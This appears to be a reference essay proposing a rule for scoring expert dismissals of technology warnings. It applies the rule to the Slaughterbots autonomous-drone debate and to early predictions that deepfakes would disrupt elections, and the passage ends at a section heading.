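# When experts dismiss warnings about new technology: how the judgments aged

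## Advocacy scenarios, dismissals and how to score them

People who worry about a new technology often argue by describing one bad future in detail, including who uses the technology, against whom, and how many people suffer. Other experts often reply that nothing of the kind will happen. Governments and the public have to decide whom to believe well before events show who was right, and many of them rely on a precedent, such as the eminent scientist who called a thing impossible shortly before somebody did it, or the panic about a harm that never happened. How reliable such replies have been is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer fairly because the warnings and the replies both tend to combine several claims.

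An advocacy scenario is a concrete description of a harmful future, published to win support for action against it. One example is the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, in which terrorists obtain tiny drones that recognise faces and kill. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the main person behind the film, told the journalist Lucien Crowder (2017) that he and his colleagues had been failing to make officials and the public understand the risk of autonomous weapons.

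A dismissal is a public judgment by a relevant expert that such a scenario is impossible, very unlikely, far off or unimportant. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, called the film "very much science fiction" in a reply that CNAS (2017) posted on 22 December.

The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), describes scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods", so strictly speaking they are not forecasts. Campaigners and their audiences seldom keep to that definition. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists*, for example, describes policymakers who use fictional scenarios to make predictions about AI and other emerging technologies. Most advocacy scenarios also assume, without saying so, that nobody acts in time. An expert who says "it won't happen" may therefore be contradicting something the campaigners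 never quite asserted. The expert's denial is easier to score than the scenario because it usually is an assertion.

### What "it won't happen" can deny

Two experts can both say "it won't happen" and agree on little else. One thinks nobody can build the device. The other thinks any competent student could build it, but that the police would cope. For a scenario to come true, five things have to hold, and each is a link in the chain:

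- Capability: somebody can make the technology do what the scenario describes, at least once, in a laboratory or a demonstration.
- Production: somebody can make it in the quantity, and at the price and reliability, that the scenario needs. For software this link is close to trivial.
- Access: the people who would do the harm can obtain the technology and work it.
- Failure of defences: countermeasures, laws and ordinary caution do not stop it.
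- Harm at the stated scale: the damage reaches roughly the size described, which is a much stronger condition than some damage occurring.

*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a National Academy of Sciences report for the US Defense Department, divides the problem in a similar way. It judges each possible misuse of biology on four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable it is as a weapon, what expertise and resources an attacker needs, and how far defenders could mitigate the result. It gives the factors no numbers or relative weights because they overlap. The five links overlap too. For instance, cheap production makes access easier, and wide access strains defences.

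Experts who disagree in public are often talking about different links in a scenario. Russell told Breaking Defense that the technology for a working prototype of a killer drone already existed and that the barrier was mass production. In the same article, Scharre listed ways to stop small drones, including jamming, nets and bullets. The two claims are compatible. Scharre wrote in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree sharply about how it will play out, and that the disagreement is as much about politics and institutions as about engineering. Expertise is therefore specific to a link. A roboticist has authority on capability and perhaps on production, but not obviously on whether a militia can get the parts through customs.

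Another reason to judge the links separately is arithmetical. Suppose each of the five links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. An expert who flatly denies the whole scenario will be right about two times in three, even though each link was likely to hold if the earlier ones did. Flatly dismissing a detailed scenario is therefore fairly safe, and a good record of doing so is weak evidence that the expert understood the technology.

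### The scoring rule

The rule for scoring dismissals is this reference's own, and it has no standing as an established method. It has four steps:

1. Quote the dismissal, with its date.
2. Name the links that the expert denied, and note any that the expert granted or left alone.
3. Give each denied link a verdict as of December 2026.
4. Record any deadline the expert set, and the number of years from the statement to the first contrary event, meaning the earliest documented event that contradicts the denial.

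The verdict is "held" if what the expert denied had not happened by the expert's own deadline, or by December 2026 if the expert gave none. This verdict is provisional for anyone who said "never". The verdict is "failed" if the thing did happen within that time. It is "unresolved" if the evidence is missing or seriously in dispute, the deadline has not passed, or the expert's words were too vague to test.

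A dismissal cannot count as wrong about a part of a scenario that its author accepted, though people often break this rule when they collect embarrassing quotations. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reported that Scharre agreed the technology for killer drones exists but disputed the rest of the story. Early in 2018, Scharre also pointed to an attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and predicted more like it. A later attack by a militia with a handful of drones is therefore not evidence against him.

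The links differ in importance from case to case and depend on one another, so the verdicts can't be added up into a total score, such as two-thirds when two links held and one failed.

### An invented case

Suppose in May 2014 a consumer group publishes a story in which burglars photograph house keys from across the street, print copies at home and rob 10,000 homes in one city within a year. On 10 June 2014 a lock engineer tells a newspaper: "Yes, you can copy a key from a photograph. But nobody will sell a printed key that survives a real lock this decade. If it ever came to that, people would fit better locks. You will not see a wave of burglaries." The table shows how the engineer's reply scores against later events, which are also invented.

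| Link | The engineer's position | Events to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Granted | Hobbyists copy keys from photographs | None |
| Production | Denied until the end of 2019 | In June 2017 a firm starts selling printed keys that work | Failed, after 3 years |
| Access | Not mentioned | Anyone can order one | None |
| Failure of defences | Denied: people would fit better locks | Better locks are on sale, few people buy them, and nobody has tested them against printed keys | Unresolved |
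| Harm at the stated scale | Denied | The city's police record 40 such burglaries in the worst year | Held |

The engineer was right that the story would not come true but wrong about a step on the way to it, and a single mark of "right" or "wrong" would lose one of those facts. The deadline matters too. If the firm had started selling its keys in June 2022, the engineer's denial about production would have held, and the record would include a contrary event after eight years. Readers could then see that the engineer was right about the decade without concluding that printed keys were impossible.

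The warning itself was partly right. A warning counts as true if its hazard proved real, and as a false alarm if the hazard proved absent or negligible. Forty burglaries a year is a small but real hazard, so a fair judge could call the consumer group's warning true and still say that the engineer was right to deny a crime wave.

### Harms that people averted

Some harms are averted at least partly because people acted on a warning. An expert who dismissed the warning then looks right for a reason unrelated to their argument.

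Good evidence can sometimes show that a warning did not come true because people acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. International agreements later stopped most production. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody had regulated these chemicals and production had grown by 3 per cent a year. That world loses 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, and the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin more than doubles in northern midlatitude summers by 2060. The exact figures depend on the assumed growth rate, but laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere had independently established the link between CFCs and ozone loss,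 so the ozone layer's survival does not vindicate those who dismissed the 1974 warning.

Few cases have a model that good. For example, *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) credits repairs of the Year 2000 computer bug with averting serious disruption, while Meadows (2000) thought that explanation "lost all credibility" once midnight had passed quietly in Asia and Russia.

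Harm at the stated scale counts as unresolved if there is credible evidence that the response to the warning prevented it. A response alone is not enough, because somebody nearly always responds, and almost no dismissal could hold by that standard. The exception is for experts who predicted the response. Scharre told Breaking Defense that a growing drone threat would give people more reason to invest in countermeasures. If people invest and the countermeasures work, his prediction was right, and a denial that defences would fail has held.

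### Words that no event could refute

Many dismissals, like many warnings, are too vague to be proved wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, complained in *Edge Master Class 2015* that pundits leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood, so nobody can check their accuracy afterwards. He said people take "could" and "might", in isolation, to mean anything from about a 10 per cent chance to about 85 per cent.

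Careful professionals do little better at stating odds clearly. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the American intelligence officer Sherman Kent recalled an official estimate from March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department reader asked what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the reader, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their odds ranged from 20 to 80 at the low end to 80 to 20 at the high end.

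When a speaker calls a warning "overblown", "hype" or "science fiction", the word alone doesn't show which link the speaker doubts. If the surrounding text supplies the missing claim, the rule is to score that claim. Otherwise the verdict is unresolved, which is a little generous to experts who speak loosely.

Hedged dismissals are harder to score. On the scale that Kent proposed, "unlikely" means a chance of around one in four, and events with that chance happen often. If an expert called something unlikely, a "failed" verdict means only that it happened. No single event can show that the expert reasoned badly. Showing that would require a long run of numerical forecasts from the same person.

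### Harm by another route

A scenario can also get the details wrong while a similar harm happens in another way. Suppose that thieves in the invented city never adopt printed keys but learn to relay the radio signals of wireless car keys, and steal 10,000 cars. The consumer group will say that it warned everyone about copied keys, but the engineer will reply, correctly, that the warning was about houses.

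Each dismissal is scored on the expert's own words. The engineer denied that there would be a wave of burglaries, so that verdict stays at "held", with the car thefts noted beside it. If the engineer had said that copied keys would never matter to crime of any sort, the thefts would count as a failure. Under a looser standard, almost every warning would eventually count as having come true. The National Academy of Sciences committee observed that one can draw up an almost limitless list of malicious things to do with biology, and given enough time, something will resemble an item on it. The note about the car thefts still matters because the public cared about being robbed more than about the method.

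### Choice of cases

A case qualifies if a named expert made a dated public statement in response to an identifiable warning. These conditions exclude a lot, including anonymous officials, the supposed consensus of a field, and remarks that survive only in someone else's anecdote. They also bias the sample, because warnings that nobody noticed drew no dismissals, and nobody had a reason to keep a dismissal of something that then came to nothing.

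That tilt is a form of selection bias, the distortion that arises when people remember or choose cases because of how they ended. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 dismissals failed, and people remember 30 per cent of the failures and 1 per cent of the rest. They therefore remember 30 failures and 9 successes, so 77 per cent of the dismissals they remember failed, although the true figure is 10 per cent. A sceptic who collects old panics about bicycles and electricity introduces the opposite bias.

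Drones, deepfakes, gene drives and cyberweapons make usable case histories because they drew loud warnings and well-documented replies, but for the same reason they are not a random sample. Even a random sample of four would be too small to estimate the failure rate of dismissals with much precision. If all four dismissals had failed, the true failure rate could still be as low as 47 per cent, since that rate produces four failures out of four about one time in twenty. If two had failed, the usual 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 7 to 93 per cent. Scoring several experts on each technology does not help much, because experts in one field read each other and tend to be right or wrong together. Estimating a failure rate would require a base rate, the share of cases in a comparable group that turned out a given way, and somebody would have to list the cases in that group without regard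 to how they ended.

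## Autonomous drones: the Slaughterbots dispute

The dispute over *Slaughterbots* is a good first case because both sides wrote at length, answered each other by name and agreed about most of the engineering. In the film, which lasts just under eight minutes, the head of a fictional arms company stands on a stage and demonstrates a palm-sized drone that flies at a mannequin and blasts open its skull. He tells the audience that $25 million worth of these drones would kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against the US Congress and against university students in several countries.

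Russell supplied a one-page outline, and the studio Space Digital produced the film, in which every drone was computer-generated. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, funded it. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins 2017) described the launch in Geneva on 13 November 2017, where more than 70 countries were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The campaigners wanted a binding ban on weapons that select and attack people without human control. By the end of 2018 the film had more than 70 million views, according to the US government study *Drone Swarms*.

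Earlier campaigning focused on machines that kill the wrong people by accident. Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that he had come to think this focus was a strategic mistake, because the larger danger was scale. Flying ten thousand remotely piloted drones at once takes something like ten thousand pilots, but if software picks the targets, a handful of people can launch as many drones as they can buy. Once the machine makes the decision, he told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want". He also accepted that an attacker with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who still fly them better, and that autonomy becomes necessary only for tens of thousands.

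Russell guessed that a wartime crash project could produce the film's weapon in under two years. As far as is publicly known, nobody has run such a project, so the guess remains untested.

### Scharre's objections

Scharre was not a natural sceptic about military robots. He had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and The Nation (2024) calls him an early enthusiast of robot swarms, on the strength of a report he wrote in 2014. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he allowed that the film worked well as propaganda but said it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. His case, which Mind Matters quotes at length, was that the story needs four things to be true:

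- Governments build lethal micro-drones in bulk, as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep weapons of military quality away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out coordinated attacks on a large scale.

He said these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best" to "completely fanciful", but didn't say which were which. This makes it hard to judge how strongly he rejected each one, since a person can find an assumption questionable and still think it has a fair chance of being true.

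Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones. He said chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. The film-makers had foreseen something like this, since their larger drones blow holes in walls to let the small ones through. Scharre's answer was to build defences in layers.

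He distinguished the film's polished factory product, which he thought governments could control, from anything a terrorist might put together at home. The technology for turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon was, he wrote, "already too ubiquitous to stop", much as nobody can stop terrorists from driving cars into crowds. He therefore accepted that the technology was feasible and expected terrorists to have a rough version of it. This was also part of his case against a treaty, which he argued would do nothing about weapons that people make in a garage.

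### The answer and the rejoinder

Russell, Aguirre and colleagues (2018) replied on 23 January with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark are physicists who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, and the fourth author was Ariel Conn. The four began with the claim that scale follows logically from autonomy, because a few people can launch any number of weapons that need no individual supervision.

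Russell and colleagues' evidence on production was the Switchblade, a US anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres. Manufacturers were already mass-producing it, and it came with a launcher for several at once. It still needed a radio link to an operator, but a Pentagon programme called CODE aimed to let drones hunt in packs with intermittent contact at best. In 2016, three US fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones that flew as a coordinated group. The Perdix carried no weapons, and Russell and colleagues said only that it was hard to explain why the Air Force would want 103 drones in close formation just for reconnaissance.

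The argument about defences used the Blitz as its example. Britain had every reason to stop the German bombers, yet after nine months and 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were no more than 1.5 per cent effective, lower than at the start. The comparison shows that a desperate country can go most of a year without a defence that works, but it doesn't show what happens in the third or fourth year of a war.

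They expected mass-produced micro-drones to cost less than an AK-47, and cited an estimate that Islamic State had a budget of $2 billion in 2015. That would buy a million weapons at $2,000 each, or four million at $500, if a black market offered them. A state can already send thousands of tanks or aircraft into an attack, but an armed group can reach that scale only with autonomous weapons. An arms race would therefore shift power from states, which treaties and trade restrain, to groups without those restraints.

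Scharre published a rejoinder at the start of February. In the opening, which CNAS posted, he wrote that he wanted to show readers where the two sides disagreed, not to argue further. He cited the 13 drones at the Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats that had just attacked a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted that non-state groups would carry out more such attacks, on a larger scale, with greater autonomy and eventually with drones that cooperate in swarms. But he did not think these groups were likely to get enough drones, or good enough ones, for the drones to reasonably count as weapons of mass destruction.

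That narrowed the factual dispute to how large the worst attack could be. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point later argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms count as weapons of mass destruction because they can exceed any casualty threshold. A large enough swarm probably could, but Scharre doubted that a terrorist group would ever have one.

### How the four denials stand

Scharre gave no deadlines, so his scores in the table are based on events up to December 2026. He did not specify what he meant by "large-scale" in December, but his February wording helps clarify it.

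| What Scharre denied | Link | Events to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments mass-produce micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction | Production | Ukraine and Russia field millions of cheap armed drones, mostly under human control and larger than the film's | Held |
| No effective defence exists | Failure of defences | Jamming, nets and interceptors stop many drones, but drones still cause most casualties in Ukraine | Unresolved |
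| Terrorists get weapons of military quality | Access | Armed groups and cartels adapt commercial drones; nobody has documented a face-seeking weapon in their hands | Held |
| Terrorists mount large coordinated attacks | Access, and harm at the stated scale | The deadliest attacks have killed dozens of people, not thousands | Held |

Two of the three "held" verdicts depend on qualifying words in Scharre's list. He doubted mass production *as weapons of mass destruction* and access to weapons *of military quality*. Quoting him without those words can easily make him look wrong.

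### Cheap drones in bulk

Russell saw mass production as the barrier, but an author at Lawfare wrote that a simple estimate showed these weapons "would not be difficult to mass-produce". Events have supported the Lawfare author, at least for drones somewhat larger than the film's. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that Ukraine and Russia have deployed millions of drones, to which commanders attribute up to 70 to 80 per cent of casualties. It also describes $500 drones destroying rocket launchers worth $5 million, so Russell and colleagues were about right on price.

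The typical weapon of that war still differs from the film's. It is a racing-style quadcopter that carries a grenade or an anti-tank charge, so it is far too big to sit in a palm, and a pilot steers it through video goggles. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that tens of thousands of drones were on the Ukrainian front lines, that people controlled most of them remotely, and that the drones were not really working together.

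Aguirre forecast that AI could push the cost of killing one person in war below $400. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises philanthropists, compared Ukraine's drones with this forecast and judged them "almost there". That looks generous, because at $500 apiece, each drone would have to kill 1.25 people on average to bring the cost down to $400, and many drones miss, crash or hit equipment.

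As far as the public record shows, no government has mass-produced palm-sized lethal drones for use against populations, so Scharre's denial about production has held up. He never wrote that small armed drones would stay scarce, and anyone who took him to mean that would have been badly misled.

### Nets, jammers and interceptors

Both armies in Ukraine have invested in countermeasures, as Scharre predicted to Breaking Defense (2019). They jam the radio signals that drones depend on, hang nets over supply roads and weld cages onto vehicles. The nets and cages are similar to the chicken wire suggested in 2017. Since 2024, Ukraine has also developed cheap interceptor drones that chase and ram larger attack drones.

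To counter jamming, some makers of attack drones now guide them through a long optical fibre, which no jammer can affect, and others give them enough software to finish an attack alone. *Ukranian Drones*, an account of the fighting in 2025, describes a semi-autonomous model called the Bumblebee attacking a warehouse in Borysivka. After drones with human pilots had missed, the Bumblebee flew on without its crew's command, kept its sensors on the building, corrected its course and exploded against an outer wall. It was unclear whether anyone inside was hurt. Russell and colleagues had expected this autonomy when they cited CODE, and it weakens the case for relying on jamming in particular.

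Defences can also fail when an attack comes from a direction they weren't built to cover. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia, and damaged or destroyed a number of strategic bombers. Defences against aircraft and missiles from abroad were of little use against quadcopters that took off close to the bases. War on the Rocks had quoted Tegmark on the horror of a million killer drones leaving the back of a single truck. Ukraine launched far fewer drones and needed several trucks, but the attack showed that launching drones from trucks could work.

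Larger drones also get through. In a Carnegie Endowment interview (2026), the economist Alexandra Prokopenko said that Russia went from no drone attacks on its territory before 2022 to an average of eleven strikes or crashes a day by the end of 2025. Her figure combines strikes and crashes, so it cannot show how many drones the defenders stopped.

Scharre's claim that effective defences exist is "unresolved", partly because he never said how effective they had to be. He was right if they only need to stop many drones, and Russell's remark in 2017 that he knew of no effective countermeasures has aged poorly by that standard. But if defences must keep people under attack reasonably safe, the front line in Ukraine is strong evidence against him. Ukraine also differs from the film, because both armies there expect drones every hour, whereas the film's victims were students in a lecture hall.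 Chicken wire protects only the places where somebody has already put it up, and nobody has yet had to defend an unprepared city against a swarm.

### What armed groups have done

Since 2018, armed groups have used drones more often and more destructively, as Scharre predicted. Mexican cartels drop explosives from commercial drones on rivals, soldiers and villages. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to bomb Israeli observation posts at the start of its attack. Two days earlier, drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The Syrian health ministry counted 89 dead, including women and children. Nobody claimed the attack, and the government blamed armed opposition groups.

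The Homs attack is probably the closest that a non-state group has come to the film's massacres, if such a group was responsible, but it was on the scale of a large car bombing. The attack of 7 October was much larger and killed about 1,200 people, but men with guns did most of the killing. It shows that an armed group can organise a large, coordinated attack. The attacks of 11 September had already shown this sixteen years before Scharre doubted it in 2017, so he can only have meant attacks with drones.

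There has been less progress in autonomy. War on the Rocks noted that the drones in the 2018 attack in Syria followed preprogrammed GPS coordinates to a fixed target, so they navigated on their own but did not choose their victims. Most later attacks by armed groups seem to have relied on pilots. Russell's own reasoning in 2017 explains this fairly well, since a group with a few dozen drones gains little from autonomy. Even in Spiderweb, a state-backed operation prepared over about eighteen months, each drone had its own pilot, according to President Zelensky.

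Scharre's denial that terrorists would get weapons "of military quality" has held on his terms, but the distinction he drew between military and hobby drones matters less now. In 2017 "military quality" meant something like a Switchblade, which a defence contractor made and a government could lock in an armoury. Drones that soldiers and volunteers assemble from hobby parts now do much of the killing in Ukraine. Keeping terrorists away from military stock protects the public less when armies use what anyone can order. Scharre (2026) has since written that affordable drones and AI are giving non-state groups "the chance to punch above their weight".

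### Weapons that choose their own targets

Hardly anyone on record denied outright that a machine could find and attack a person by itself. Russell recalled that the Russian ambassador asked him angrily in Geneva in 2017 why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. This would be the plainest dismissal in the dispute, but Russell's account is the only source for it, so this report does not score it. Sceptics weren't the only people who gave long timelines. According to Russell, Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners had insisted that autonomous weapons might take 20 to 30 years, when his colleagues in robotics were saying "18 months, tops". When Scharre gave a talk in May 2018, his hosts at the Carnegie Council (2018) said the technology was not there yet but would be very soon.

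People often date the arrival of such weapons to Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 on the retreat of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. In Russell's summary, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged" them, but he added the word "autonomously". The panel attributed the attacks to ordinary armed drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that had chosen its own target. The report is good evidence that a weapon advertised as autonomous reached a battlefield, but weak evidence that anyone used it autonomously.

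A more specific claim, from the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, appeared on 10 June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces tested ten drones around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. Once in "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers, with no human involved in the decision to strike. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. Ukraine's official position is that it fields no systems that select and engage targets autonomously, and it prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception.

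Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, says he supplied the technology and spoke to the magazine New Scientist at a press conference arranged by the Ukrainian embassy. He also sells drones, and a story about one that needs no operator is good advertising. Still, he described the episode as a test and said Ukraine had never put the technology into wider use, a more modest claim than a salesman might have made. His account is plausible but unproven, because there is no video, named unit or second witness to support it.

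If the account is true, drones selected and killed people less than seven years after the film. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, quotes the drone maker as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". That describes a weapon for clearing an area where everyone is an enemy, whereas the film's drones target one person in a crowd, or one category of people, and spare the rest.

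Founders Pledge mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto Russian soldiers' faces and then fires. That sounds much closer to the Slaughterbots scenario, but finding a face, which phones have done for years, is easier than recognising whose it is. A drone that does it in combat would be a serious weapon, but it still could not kill only the people on a list. Founders Pledge also notes that a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025 resolved "no" in January 2025. The Chasiv Yar claim would not change that, because nobody says the drones were used to target a particular person.

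Campaigners have not always made these distinctions. In *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), the Future of Life Institute recalled that critics had called the first film unrealistic and technically unfeasible, and said that slaughterbots had since appeared on the battlefield. This answers people who doubted the capability, but not Scharre. It also holds only if "slaughterbot" covers any weapon with autonomous targeting, including one as large as a dinner plate that carries three pounds of explosive.

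### Civilians and the missing treaty

As in the film, drones that can kill a person are now cheap and plentiful, and some can finish an attack without an operator. The small explosive charge was realistic too. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre tested a 3-gram shaped charge on a model head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of survival. But the film was about the mass killing of civilians by micro-drones that seek out faces, and nobody has documented even a small attack of that kind.

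In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians with small drones for months in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The attacks had killed almost 150 people. The operators could see on video whom they were about to kill. As in the film, cheap drones were used to kill selectively, but humans piloted them on behalf of a government, and far fewer people died. Scharre's denials still hold, since he was writing about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, but the people of Kherson might reasonably feel that the film was closer to their experience than his reply was.

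The campaign has not won a ban, so it would be hard to credit a ban with averting the massacre. The CCW works by consensus, and its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Stop Killer Robots coalition had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The United States and Russia were opposed. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at around two in the morning on the last night of bargaining, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

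Softer forms of restraint may have done some good. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Ukraine claims to follow a stricter rule. But a simpler explanation for why nobody has mass-produced the film's weapon is that the governments that could afford it have wanted drones that destroy vehicles and kill soldiers, while armed groups have managed with human pilots. Both could change. Scharre himself told 80,000 Hours that warfare would probably shift towards autonomous, cooperating swarms over the next several decades.

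In December 2017, Russell put the odds of a ban within a decade at less than even. The experts assigned to draft the instrument have until the end of 2028, a year after that decade ends. Only then will states decide whether it should be legally binding.

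## Deepfakes: predictions of election chaos

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording in which machine-learning software makes a real person appear to do or say something they never did or said. The name comes from a Reddit user who began pasting the faces of famous actresses into pornography in late 2017. Within months, commentators were asking how the same software might affect an election. Their predictions are easier to check than those about killer drones, because elections have known dates and most democracies have held at least two since then.

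The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the best-known early warning in *Deepfakes*, an essay that Lawfare published on 21 February 2018. They described nine "terrifying possibilities", including fake footage of soldiers murdering civilians, a fake announcement of a missile strike on Los Angeles, and an audio clip that "reveals" a candidate's crimes on the eve of an election. Their longer law review article, *Deep Fakes*, explained that voters decide in a short period and can't take their decision back, so a fake released late enough can reach them before its victim can disprove it. Chesney and Citron wrote that this tactic, if done well, was "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". They gave no deadline, so elections that deepfakes don't tip can't disprove the prediction.

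### The bet

In June 2018, Rebecca Crootof, a researcher at Yale Law School, bet that a deepfake video would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world by the end of the year. To win the bet, and a Manhattan cocktail, she needed the video to pass 2 million views before anyone debunked it. Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard and MIT programme on the ethics of AI, bet against her. Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018) quotes WIRED's account of the bet.

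Hwang won the bet on the agreed terms, though there seems to be no public record of him receiving the drink. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected the US midterms that November. The closest case elsewhere was a short-lived anti-Trump video in Belgium, which a known political group had openly sponsored and made with ordinary editing software.

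The bet covered about six months and set a high threshold, so Hwang's win is weak evidence about the longer run. He was willing to go beyond those terms, though.

### Why sceptics expected so little

Hwang gave his reasons that December in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes?* (2018). "Propagandists are pragmatists," he wrote, who want to spread as much disinformation as possible for as little money as possible. He argued that a Photoshopped image or a false caption on a real photograph was usually enough, while machine learning required data, computing power and expertise. He bet that deepfakes would make no significant appearance in the 2020 elections either, and thought they might never become a significant threat.

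The journalist Russell Brandom reached a similar conclusion in 2019 from nearly the opposite premise. In The Verge's *Deepfake propaganda is not a real problem*, he said the technology was already cheap and easy to get and use, but "just isn't useful" for propaganda. Political trolls had never been busier, he wrote, yet the tens of thousands of fake accounts that Twitter and Facebook had unmasked hadn't produced a single deepfake video.

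Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, a paper for a NATO research centre in Riga, expected deepfakes to arrive once their cost fell. But if they were useless to propagandists, as Brandom thought, falling costs would change very little.

Both men could point to how well crude edits worked. In May 2019 somebody slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. The edit required no machine learning. The altered video had more than 3 million views, according to Valley News, a million more than Crootof's bet required.

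The sceptics also trusted detection. In the NATO paper, Hwang explained that the most common fakes should be the easiest to catch, because detection software learns from examples and a popular face-swapping app puts many examples online. A custom-built model doesn't, so Hwang thought the main danger came from a few tailored fakes that a well-funded campaign held back until a crucial moment. In a second paper that year, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang wrote that crude deepfakes could be "kept largely at bay".

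Specialists in detection were more pessimistic. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, told The Washington Post, in an article that Valley News reprinted, that people working on making fakes outnumbered those working on catching them by 100 to 1. Brookings' *Fighting deepfakes when detection fails* predicted that automated detection would probably become impossible in the relatively near future. Some of the sceptics' own evidence also cast doubt on detection software. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023), by the analyst Peter Carlyon, cites an MIT study in which people put the chance that a convincing video of Vladimir Putin was fake at 70 per cent, while the leading detection software put it at 8 per cent. Carlyon used this to argue that people are good at spotting fakes, because they can ask whether Putin would say such a thing.

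The argument about persuasion has the best evidence behind it. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, collected experiments on whether campaigns change votes at all:

- A pooled analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections found an average effect of zero on whom people voted for. Nine further experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero.
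- An eight-month social media campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had small effects on turnout.
- Removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election had no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

If professionals who spend billions of dollars can barely sway voters, an anonymous forger should struggle too. The forger also has to get people's attention, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued that AI lowers the cost of producing false content but not of distributing it.

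I don't think these experiments settle the matter, because they measured the average effect of many ordinary campaign messages, while Chesney and Citron were worried about one exceptional hoax just before an election.

A very small average effect can decide a very close race, such as Florida in 2000, where 537 votes settled the presidency. *How Much Difference Can AI Deep Fakes Really Make in Elections?* (Mind Matters, 2019) quotes John Villasenor of Brookings making this point, that a deepfake only has to damage a candidate's credibility with enough voters to make a difference.

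Experts as a whole did not dismiss the warnings. In a large survey that Simon and Altay cite, 86 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. AI researchers know what the software can do, but people who study voters are better placed to judge whether a video changes votes, and many of the firmest sceptics relied on research about voters.

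### Slovakia and New Hampshire

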